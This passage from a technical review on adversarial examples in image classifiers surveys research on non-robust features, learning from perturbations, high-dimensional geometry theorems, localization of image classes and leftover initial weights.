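Li and colleagues tested whether three methods of training without labels also find non-robust features, as one might expect if these features belong to the data. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features gave 0.645 of the accuracy of natural images in training with labels, but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Robust features gave 0.880 with labels and 0.861 with a diffusion model.

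The same pattern appeared in the other direction. A second dataset started from noise and was given the non-robust features of a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network. Contrastive training on this dataset gave an accuracy of 60.02%, but ordinary training with labels gave only 18.71%.

Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between kinds of training, although they transferred well between different network designs trained with labels. In one test, attacks on the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. But the contrastive attack transferred better when Li and colleagues reduced the objective to its core, which compares the network's representations of the altered and original images. That attack lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

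Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class. The comparison fails in an important way, because a planted pattern doesn't help a network classify images that lack it. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues were tested on unaltered photographs, so whatever they learned must have a counterpart in those photographs.

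Li and colleagues' results weaken the explanation of transfer, because they suggest that two networks share a vulnerability to a fragile pattern in the data only if training leads both of them to use it. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for something like this when they wrote that some network designs might never learn a given feature. Li and colleagues didn't test the fixed-target images, and their results don't show that non-robust features are non-discriminative.

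### When learning from perturbations must work

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof that a network can learn in this way. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. For an input z, its answer is the sign of

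λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + λ₂y₂(x₂·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z),

where x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N their labels (+1 or −1) and the λs positive weights. The boundary is therefore linear, and the most efficient attack moves an image along the sum of all the λₖyₖxₖ. Every perturbation is a weighted sum of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

The decision boundary of a network trained on the mislabelled images has two parts. One comes from the images and their wrong labels, and the other comes from the perturbations and is a multiple of the original network's boundary. If the target labels are random, the contributions of the images mostly cancel out, while those of the perturbations add up. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all N training images, the part from the perturbations grows relative to the other at least in proportion to √N, so with enough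 training images the new network gives the same answer as the original. It may not do so for test images that closely resemble a few training images and are nearly unrelated to the rest.

The proof requires strong assumptions. Images must be at right angles to one another, which photographs generally are not, and the proof covers only random labels and perturbations that shrink as the training set grows. To extend the analysis to flipped labels, the two-class counterpart of fixed targets, Kumano and colleagues assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the fixed-target experiment was meant to show.

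The same three researchers removed the restrictions on the data and on the size of the perturbations in a later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). Their result instead requires a very wide hidden layer, whose units barely change during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square is about 9.4 million, before any other factors, although 100 units were enough in their experiments with 100 inputs. The perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on images similar to the perturbed one.

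Kumano and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, a network trained on the perturbations alone, without the images underneath, agrees with the original network on an input. The conditions use a formula that approximates each network's output in terms of the training images. The original network's formula must place the input clearly on one side of the decision boundary, the new network's formula must also place it clearly on one side, and the two sides must match. The first two conditions are easier to meet when each input has more values. More training images, larger perturbations and longer training help only up to a point. The proof covers only features that are combinations of the training images, and Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks probably use more abstract ones.

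Both papers prove that the new network agrees with the original one, but not that its predictions are correct. The later theorem holds for any distribution of data, including one in which the labels are random. In the earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of pure noise with random labels. They then trained a new network on 10,000 other noise images with perturbations made against the first network. When each image had 10,000 input values, the new network reproduced the random labels of the original images with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% without the perturbations. Perturbations can therefore pass on labels that a network has only memorised, as in Wallace's example. The theory explains how the new network copies the first, but only accuracy on new images can show that the copied patterns belong to the classes.

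On that measure the original result has held up. The earlier paper, which used a different network design, reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 77.1% for random targets and 42.8% for fixed ones under an ℓ2 limit, and 77.2% and 51.5% under an ℓ∞ limit. With fixed targets on MNIST under an ℓ∞ limit, however, accuracy was 10.3%, no better than guessing. When the perturbations were added to images of noise, accuracy was 28% to 33% on MNIST but about 10% on CIFAR-10, so on CIFAR-10 they were useful only when added to natural images. Mouton and colleagues got similar results on medical images, which extends the finding beyond everyday photographs.

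### Some perturbations, but not all

Step 2 is false as a claim about every adversarial perturbation. A new network can learn to classify unseen photographs from the perturbations that ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 networks produce, even with fixed targets, when learning from the visible content would give it the wrong answers. The classes must therefore differ along at least some of the directions these attacks use, and a network that responds to those directions is responding to information about the class.

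This result doesn't show that every perturbation carries usable information about the target class, or that any perturbation consists only of such information. The network reached 43.7% accuracy after training on 50,000 perturbed images together, and it could have done so even if many of the perturbations were useless, or if each one combined a predictive pattern with a larger amount of noise. Nakkiran's attack shows that, for the same kind of network and the same photographs, an attacker can find a perturbation without usable information about the target class for nearly every image. The mislabelled-image experiment tests only the perturbations that a particular attack finds, so it cannot measure how much of a network's vulnerability is of this kind.

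## Whether high dimension alone puts boundaries close to most inputs

Perturbations like Nakkiran's carry no usable information about the target class, so predictive features cannot explain why they are so easy to find. Several groups have looked for a geometric explanation. They start from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all the probability lies close to any set that is not very small. If a classifier's errors form such a set, almost every input has an error nearby.

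### A Gaussian cloud in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose an input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers, the same number as in a CIFAR-10 image, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared length is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so its length is about √3,072, or 55. Two such inputs are typically about 78 apart.

Now suppose a classifier errs on 1% of these inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical input can be from the nearest error, whatever shape the set of errors has. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below a. If a set has probability Φ(a), then the points within distance t of it have probability at least

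Φ(a + t).

For an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33. With t = 2.33, the formula gives Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, which is about 4% of an input's typical length. With t = 4.65, the bound rises to 99% of inputs.

The limit of 2.33 is the same in every dimension. In three dimensions, a typical input has a length of only 1.7, so an error 2.33 away would not be surprising. Adding dimensions doesn't bring errors closer, but it makes typical inputs longer and further apart, so 2.33 becomes small by comparison.

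The half-space of inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33 is an error set that reaches the limit exactly, with a probability of 1% and a median distance of 2.33. A classifier with these errors can ignore the other 3,071 coordinates, like the linear classifier discussed earlier. Another classifier might err on the longest 1% of inputs. Lengths vary little in this cloud, so those errors begin at a length of about 57.1, and a typical input reaches them by moving 1.6 outwards. This classifier is not invariant along any direction, because moving an input far enough along any line makes it longer. From a typical input, a step of about 14 in almost any direction is enough to reach the errors.

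Both classifiers obey the same limit, although one is invariant in all directions but one and the other is invariant in none. Concentration of measure restricts how stable a classifier can be in a ball around an input, but by itself it cannot refute invariance along particular directions.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The theorems differ in what they count as adversarial. Let c(x) be the true class of an input, F(x) the classifier's answer and x′ the altered input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, distinguish three conditions:

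- prediction change: F(x′) ≠ F(x)
- error region: F(x′) ≠ c(x′)
- corrupted instance: F(x′) ≠ c(x)

The three definitions nearly always agree when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter the true class. They differ for a perfect classifier, which has no error region but still changes its prediction when an input crosses from one true class into another. A theorem about prediction changes can therefore hold for a classifier that never makes a mistake.

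### Small error rates and nearby errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, where a point's class is the sphere it lies on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They attacked it by sliding points along their own sphere, which cannot change the true class. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

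They proved that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the matching value of a. In 500 dimensions this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit whenever they made enough errors to measure.

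Here, a point's class depends only on its distance from the origin, so moving the point along a sphere centered there does not change its class. If a network's prediction changes during that movement, the network is not invariant to non-discriminative directions, and the conclusion of the argument against invariance is true for that network.

But the high dimension doesn't force a network to make errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

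α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates of the input. It separates the spheres perfectly if every α lies between 1/1.3² and 1. With 50 million training points, the network learned such a solution. With one million, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point the wrong values average out, whereas an attacker can move the point towards the directions where they are worst. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for concentric spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. It relies on the distances between points, which are nearly always about 1.41 times the radius on a high-dimensional sphere and hardly change under a small perturbation.

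Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could explain errors on MNIST. They constructed a half-space that was aligned with one of the directions in which digits vary most and contained 1% of the digits. The average distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. The network's errors could have been about five times as far away at nearly the same error rate, so the error rate alone doesn't explain how close they are on MNIST.

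#### Any concentrated space

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a similar result for any concentrated space, of which the spheres are a special case, using the error-region definition. They define α(b) as the largest share of probability that can lie more than b away from a set containing at least half the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

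If the error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. If instead at least half were more than b from every error, then by the definition of α, all but at most α(b) of the probability would lie within b of these inputs. The errors have more probability than α(b), so at least one error would lie within b of one of these inputs, which contradicts the assumption that they are all further away. Because more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, the definition also implies that all but at most α(b₂) of the probability lies within b + b₂ of one.

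For inputs made of many independent parts, an attacker needs to change only a small share of them. With 3,072 independent values and a 1% error rate, an inequality used by Mahloujifar and colleagues implies that changing 169 values is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave to future work whether real images form a concentrated space.

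#### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made no assumptions about the distribution of images. They made many copies of a single image and added Gaussian noise to each. The copies follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly. A copy counts as an error if the network's label for it differs from the original's correct label, which is the corrupted-instance definition.

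If a linear classifier has error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, if it misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 from the clean image, while the noisy copies are about 5.54 away, or 24 times as far.

Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the same rule. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the rule predicts. The prediction can be inaccurate for a single image. For one picture of a panda, the rule predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would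 be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189, but another attack found a different wrong class only 0.024 away.

The researchers also measured the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error. For all five networks they examined, this distance was close to the theoretical maximum for any classifier with the same error rate in noise. Raising the median distance to 0.5 at σ = 0.1 would require lowering that error rate to about one in 3.5 million.

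This is good evidence that the boundary near an image usually resembles a plane, which is compatible with invariance in most directions. It doesn't show whether the one remaining direction carries class information. It also doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images at all, since high dimension doesn't prevent a classifier from getting every noisy copy right.

### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

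Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the prediction-change definition, so their result doesn't depend on any errors. They assume that a smooth generator produces the images: it takes d independent Gaussian numbers and turns them into a picture, and moving those numbers by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images with a prediction change within distance η is at least

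1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures to a typical size of about √d, so 2L is a small change if d is large and L is not. The guarantee holds even if the generator must be able to produce the altered picture. It is exact when a flat boundary separates the classes in the generator's input space and the smoothness assumption holds with equality. The most stable classifier responds to a single direction in that space, as in the Gaussian cloud.

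They then trained a generator with 100 input numbers on CIFAR-10 and compared the limit with real networks.

| Smallest change that flips a quarter of the images, as a share of image size | Any change allowed | Only pictures the generator can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical upper limit for any classifier | 10% | 10% |
| VGG network | 0.023% | 0.48% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.020% | 0.59% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.20% | 0.83% |

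The normally trained networks have boundaries more than 400 times closer than the theorem requires, and the adversarially trained network's are 50 times closer. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their limit for images is too high, because a single smoothness estimate has to cover the whole generator. They also measured changes to the generator's input numbers, where the theorem does not need to assume smoothness, and the boundaries were still four to six times closer than the limit. If the generator models the images reasonably well, geometry explains only a small part of how vulnerable these networks are.

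Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the generator with an assumption about density. Their images are points in a cube with one side of length 1 for each pixel value. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 means that it is spread evenly over the whole cube. If a classifier assigns this class to no more than half of the cube, then the share of its images that are misclassified or lie within an ℓ2 distance ε of another answer is at least

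1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The exponent used here follows Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a misprint in the original theorem. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and the share at ε = 1 is 99.3%. Two random CIFAR-sized points are about 22.6 apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison.

Theorems like these apply to any rule that gives every input a class, including the true one. If natural images were spread evenly over the cube, the correct class would change within a distance of 1 of nearly every image, and an attack that crossed that boundary would turn the image into something else. Such perturbations would fail the first step of the argument against invariance. Gaziv and colleagues did change what people saw, but with perturbations far larger than an even spread would require. Fawzi and colleagues accept that, under their own theorem, if people are robust to small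 changes, a smooth generator with very many inputs cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

#### How much the density matters

The usefulness of the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends on U. If a class fills a box with sides of 0.99 instead of 1 in 3,072 dimensions, its density U is 1/0.99³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, and the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 3. With sides of 0.5, it gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the average distance between two random points.

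Shafahi and colleagues knew of this dependence and tested whether dimension matters on its own. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable margin on the enlarged digits is exactly b times the original one. The margin grows by at least a factor of b because a classifier can average each block and classify the result as an ordinary digit, and averaging divides the ℓ2 size of any perturbation by at least b. Since the enlarged images are also b times as large in ℓ2, their vulnerability relative to their size needn't change. Normally trained networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely.

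Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training, despite the similar number of dimensions. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs, which seem to be less tightly packed than the digits. They conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

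### When a robust classifier must exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, studied the kind of data that these theorems leave out. A class is localized if most of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. (Pal and colleagues call this property concentration, which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.) Formally, for dimension n there must be a region S with

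probability of S ≥ 1 − δ and volume of S ≤ C · exp(−nε),

where C is a constant, δ is the small share of the class that may lie elsewhere, and ε is the size of the perturbations.

If a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs under perturbations of size ε, at least one class must provably be localized, meaning that most of its inputs lie in a tiny fraction of the space's volume. Robustly classified inputs must lie at least ε inside their class's region, and in high dimensions removing a thin outer layer removes almost all of a region's volume. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume when its radius shrinks by 0.01.

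Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, so that at most a fraction γ of each class lies within 2ε of the regions where the other classes are localized. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of the region of class k, after any overlaps are removed.

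They illustrate this with points on a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed point P, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A hyperplane separates the two classes. A step of 0.01 can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across it, and almost none of the second, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is much further from P. The density of the first class grows without limit near P, so U is infinite and the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee. The robust classifier in this example is linear, so it is invariant in all but one direction.

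This example refutes the claim that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable. It doesn't refute the theorems, which assume that the data are more spread out. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding one. They infer from people's robustness that natural images are probably localized, but they don't measure this.

### A test with real images at several resolutions

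Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three image collections. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has photographs of 30 dishes. The task in ResynthDB is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture. They shrank the same pictures to several sizes to vary the number of pixels without changing the subject.

For each class, they fitted a box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed

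λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

The geometric mean of the box's sides is then e^(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ over all classes rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, which corresponds to the mean side falling from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

With values like these, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for attacks of realistic size. A class confined to such a box has a U of at least e^(λn), so the formula gives no guarantee until the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed, this threshold is a typical change of about half the full range at 32 pixels and 96% of it at 96 pixels. Real attacks typically change each value by 1% or less.

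The exact values of λ are less certain. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, which the researchers expanded to at least 30,000 using flips, rotations and similar alterations. A 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 values, almost as many as there are pictures. With so few pictures per dimension, the box is bound to look thin in some directions, which probably accounts for part of the rise. The altered copies of one photograph are also much more alike than new photographs would be.

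The classes also share most of their localization. A box around the whole VegSeed collection had a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels, compared with 2.91 for the average class. The classes occupy a tiny part of the cube mainly because all seed photographs do. Nobody has shown that the classes are also separated in the way Pal and colleagues require, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to check for real images.

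#### Closer per pixel, further in total

If the theorems don't apply, the effect of resolution has to be measured. The group trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four types of training or defence, four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and the three collections. For each network, they found the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the MSE for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension rises.

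But the theorems use the total ℓ2 distance, which is √(n × MSE). The number of values n rises from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39, so the ℓ2 distance grows unless the MSE falls by at least the same factor.

| Collection and network | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | ℓ2 at 64 pixels | ℓ2 at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.91 |
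| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

CLIP is a large pretrained image network with a small classifier added on top. Its MSE on VegSeed fell tenfold, but the total ℓ2 distance almost doubled. The distance is uncertain because CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, and the conversion assumes that the MSE was measured before resizing. If it was measured afterwards, the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.16. The Food-30 rows don't have this problem, and they also show a lower MSE with a larger ℓ2 distance. On ResynthDB, the ResNet-50 became more vulnerable by both measures.

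Like the margins measured with DeepFool, all these distances are upper limits on the true distance to the boundary. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes whether the boundary can be crossed within a given distance from whether a particular attack can find a way to cross it. The experiments measure both together.

The finding that attacks become easier therefore holds for the change per pixel, which is probably the better guide to what a viewer would notice, but not generally for total distance. In the Food-30 examples, the boundary the attack found was further from the images at higher dimensions, so these examples don't show that high dimension brings the boundary closer in total distance, the measure the theorems use.

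Higher dimension does not force the MSE to fall either. A classifier for 400-pixel pictures could shrink them to 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring values and then apply the 64-pixel network. By the same reasoning as for the enlarged digits, an attacker would need roughly the same MSE as against the 64-pixel network, and an ℓ2 distance about six times as large. The trained networks were less robust than this, although in many cases they gained accuracy from the extra detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry, the data or the network design is responsible. They note that the effect was strongest on ResynthDB and suggest that it may be larger where classification relies on weak cues. That would fit the account based on non-robust features, since a larger picture can contain more faint patterns.

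## Directions that training data never occupies

A direction carries no class information if the data varies along it in the same way for every class, as with the noise in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial datasets, or if the data does not vary along it at all. Training can teach a network to ignore noise, but it provides no examples of change along a direction in which every training image has the same value.

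Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and only x₁ separates the classes. If x₂ is noise, a large weight on it pushes some training examples towards the wrong side of the boundary. This raises the loss, so training tends to reduce the weight's influence. If x₂ is always zero in the data, its weight has no effect on the loss and keeps its initial value. That value doesn't affect accuracy on such data, but if it is large, an attacker can change the classifier's output by moving x₂ slightly away from zero. The classifier is then sensitive to x₂ even though x₂ doesn't help separate the classes.

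### Weights that keep their random starting values

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple neural network. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m units, and the sign of its score decides the class:

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + u₂σ(w₂·x) + … + u_mσ(w_m·x).

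Each unit has weights wᵢ. The function σ, a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Before training, every entry of wᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and every uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m. Training changes only the wᵢ. All training inputs lie in a subspace P, so the data never vary in the ℓ directions at right angles to P.

Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. These inputs all lie in P, so the change does too. The part of wᵢ outside P, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training.

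At an input in P, suppose that k of the m units are active, meaning that they pass on a positive number. Outside P, the gradient of the score is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over these units. This is a sum of random vectors, so its size is predictable:

√(kℓ/2md) ≤ size of the gradient outside P ≤ √(2kℓ/md).

Each bound fails with a probability of at most e^(−ℓ/16).

CIFAR-10 suggests a realistic value for ℓ. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance in its images, so the other 93% of directions are nearly empty. If those directions were completely empty and half the units were active, the size of the gradient outside P would be between 0.48 and 0.96, most likely about 0.68. If an input had a score of 3 that fell at a steady rate of 0.68, a step of 4.4 outside P would bring the score to zero. An input whose values are around 1 has a length of about 55.

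A large gradient doesn't prove that the answer changes nearby, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation directly. For an input with a positive score, it is

z = α · (sum of ŵᵢ over units with negative uᵢ − sum of ŵᵢ over units with positive uᵢ).

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the product of z with any ŵᵢ depends mostly on that unit's own term in the sum. Adding z raises the input to every unit that lowers the score and reduces the input to every unit that raises it. For an input with a negative score, the attacker subtracts z instead. The direction is the same for every input in P, and the attacker has to adjust only the step size α.

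The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which allows only eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example. The bound on the size of z is also weak there. If a quarter of the units are active and count against the current answer, the bound is about 47 times the score, so even at a score of 1 it is close to the input's length of 55. The result matters mainly for much larger d, where the bound stays the same while inputs get longer. Melamed and colleagues call the requirement on ℓ a technical limitation of their proof, and their bounds on the gradient don't need it.

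### Shrinking the leftover weights

If the starting weights cause the vulnerability, smaller ones should reduce it. For starting weights with standard deviation β, the gradient outside P is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Lowering β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits this gradient to 1/√d, or 0.018 in the CIFAR-10 example. A perturbation outside P must then be comparable in length to the input itself to change the classifier's answer.

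Weight decay has a similar effect. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. Training data can offset this shrinkage only inside P, so after T steps the leftover weights outside P have shrunk to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of their original size.

Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller starting weights in the first layer, then attacked each network on 200 images. As the starting weights shrank, attacks outside the 32-dimensional subspace needed larger perturbations, and so did unrestricted attacks. The perturbations needed inside the subspace hardly changed. Leftover starting weights therefore caused part of these networks' vulnerability to unrestricted attacks, but not all of it.

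The theorems cover only two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and only data in a linear subspace. A five-layer network with all layers trained behaved the same way in a small test, but Melamed and colleagues leave data on curved surfaces as an open problem. A more serious difficulty is that real photographs vary a little in these directions. The remaining 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is enough for training to change the weights in those directions, and it may carry class information. A network can identify many CIFAR-10 images from fine detail alone, although fine detail contributes little to the variance.

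### Why blurring did not leave networks sensitive

The theory seems to conflict with an experiment in which CIFAR-10 networks trained on blurred images became invariant to the frequencies that blurring had removed. Under the theory, leftover weights should have kept the networks sensitive to those frequencies. Nobody appears to have tested why this didn't happen, so what follows is conjecture.

Networks that had already learned to use high frequencies lost their decision boundaries at those frequencies within 30 epochs of training on blurred images. Weight decay is one possible explanation, but it may be too slow. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, for example, an unused weight loses only about 44% of its size in 30 epochs of 391 steps.

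Weight sharing could explain the speed. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A 3 by 3 pixel filter has only nine weights per colour, and these determine its response to both high and low frequencies, so training on blurred images also changes its response to fine detail. In Melamed and colleagues' network, each unit has a separate weight for every input value, so it can adjust its response to one frequency without changing its response to others. Training such a network on blurred images, with and without weight decay, would help distinguish the two explanations.

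### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin had already explained how directions with little variation can make a linear classifier fragile. Suppose that the data vary widely in the direction the classifier uses, but very little in another direction z, where the class averages are equal. Rotating the boundary towards z changes few answers, because almost no data lie in the region the boundary sweeps through. For normally distributed data, the share of answers that change as the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

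(1/π) · [arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)],

where r is the standard deviation along z divided by the one in the original direction. In their example, r is 0.001 and the tilt goes from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the answers change, but the distance from the class averages to the boundary shrinks in proportion to cos θ, which makes it more than six times smaller. If the data don't vary along z at all, no answer changes at any tilt short of 90 degrees.

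Tanay and Griffin investigated why training would tilt a boundary by training support vector machines, linear classifiers fitted to leave a wide margin between classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Weaker regularisation allows a narrower margin that fits individual training images more closely. As they weakened it, the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. Below that level, training error approached zero while test error rose, the weights shifted towards directions of low variance, and the adversarial perturbations looked increasingly like faint noise. They concluded that overfitting had tilted the boundary, and suggested that something similar happens in deep networks.

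The classifier never tilted towards directions in which the training data didn't vary, because a classifier can only use a direction to fit the training set if the data varies along it. The tilt that did occur therefore can't come from initial weights left over from before training, and overfitting can't explain sensitivity to directions with no variation.

The tilt became extreme when Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data to give every direction the same variance. The classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it. Rounding errors had created tiny variations in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling had magnified them.

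Overfitting is a doubtful explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks. Jetley and colleagues found little sign of it along the most vulnerable directions, and in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model even the most accurate classifier tilts towards a low-variance direction. Tanay and Griffin allow for this in their classification of adversarial examples, which has a separate category for tilting that improves accuracy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt towards low-variance directions.

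### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel extended this explanation to curved boundaries in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the data manifold, the surface on which natural images lie, and then bends it into shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. A score that changes steeply at right angles to the surface makes this easier because the dimples can stay shallow. The same steepness lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny step off the surface.

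When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. They also compared attacks on and off the surface, which they estimated with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained the autoencoders on only two classes.

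| Collection | Dimensions of the estimated surface | Total length ÷ length along the surface, random vector | The same ratio, attack | Perturbation needed on the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack | Perturbation needed off the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

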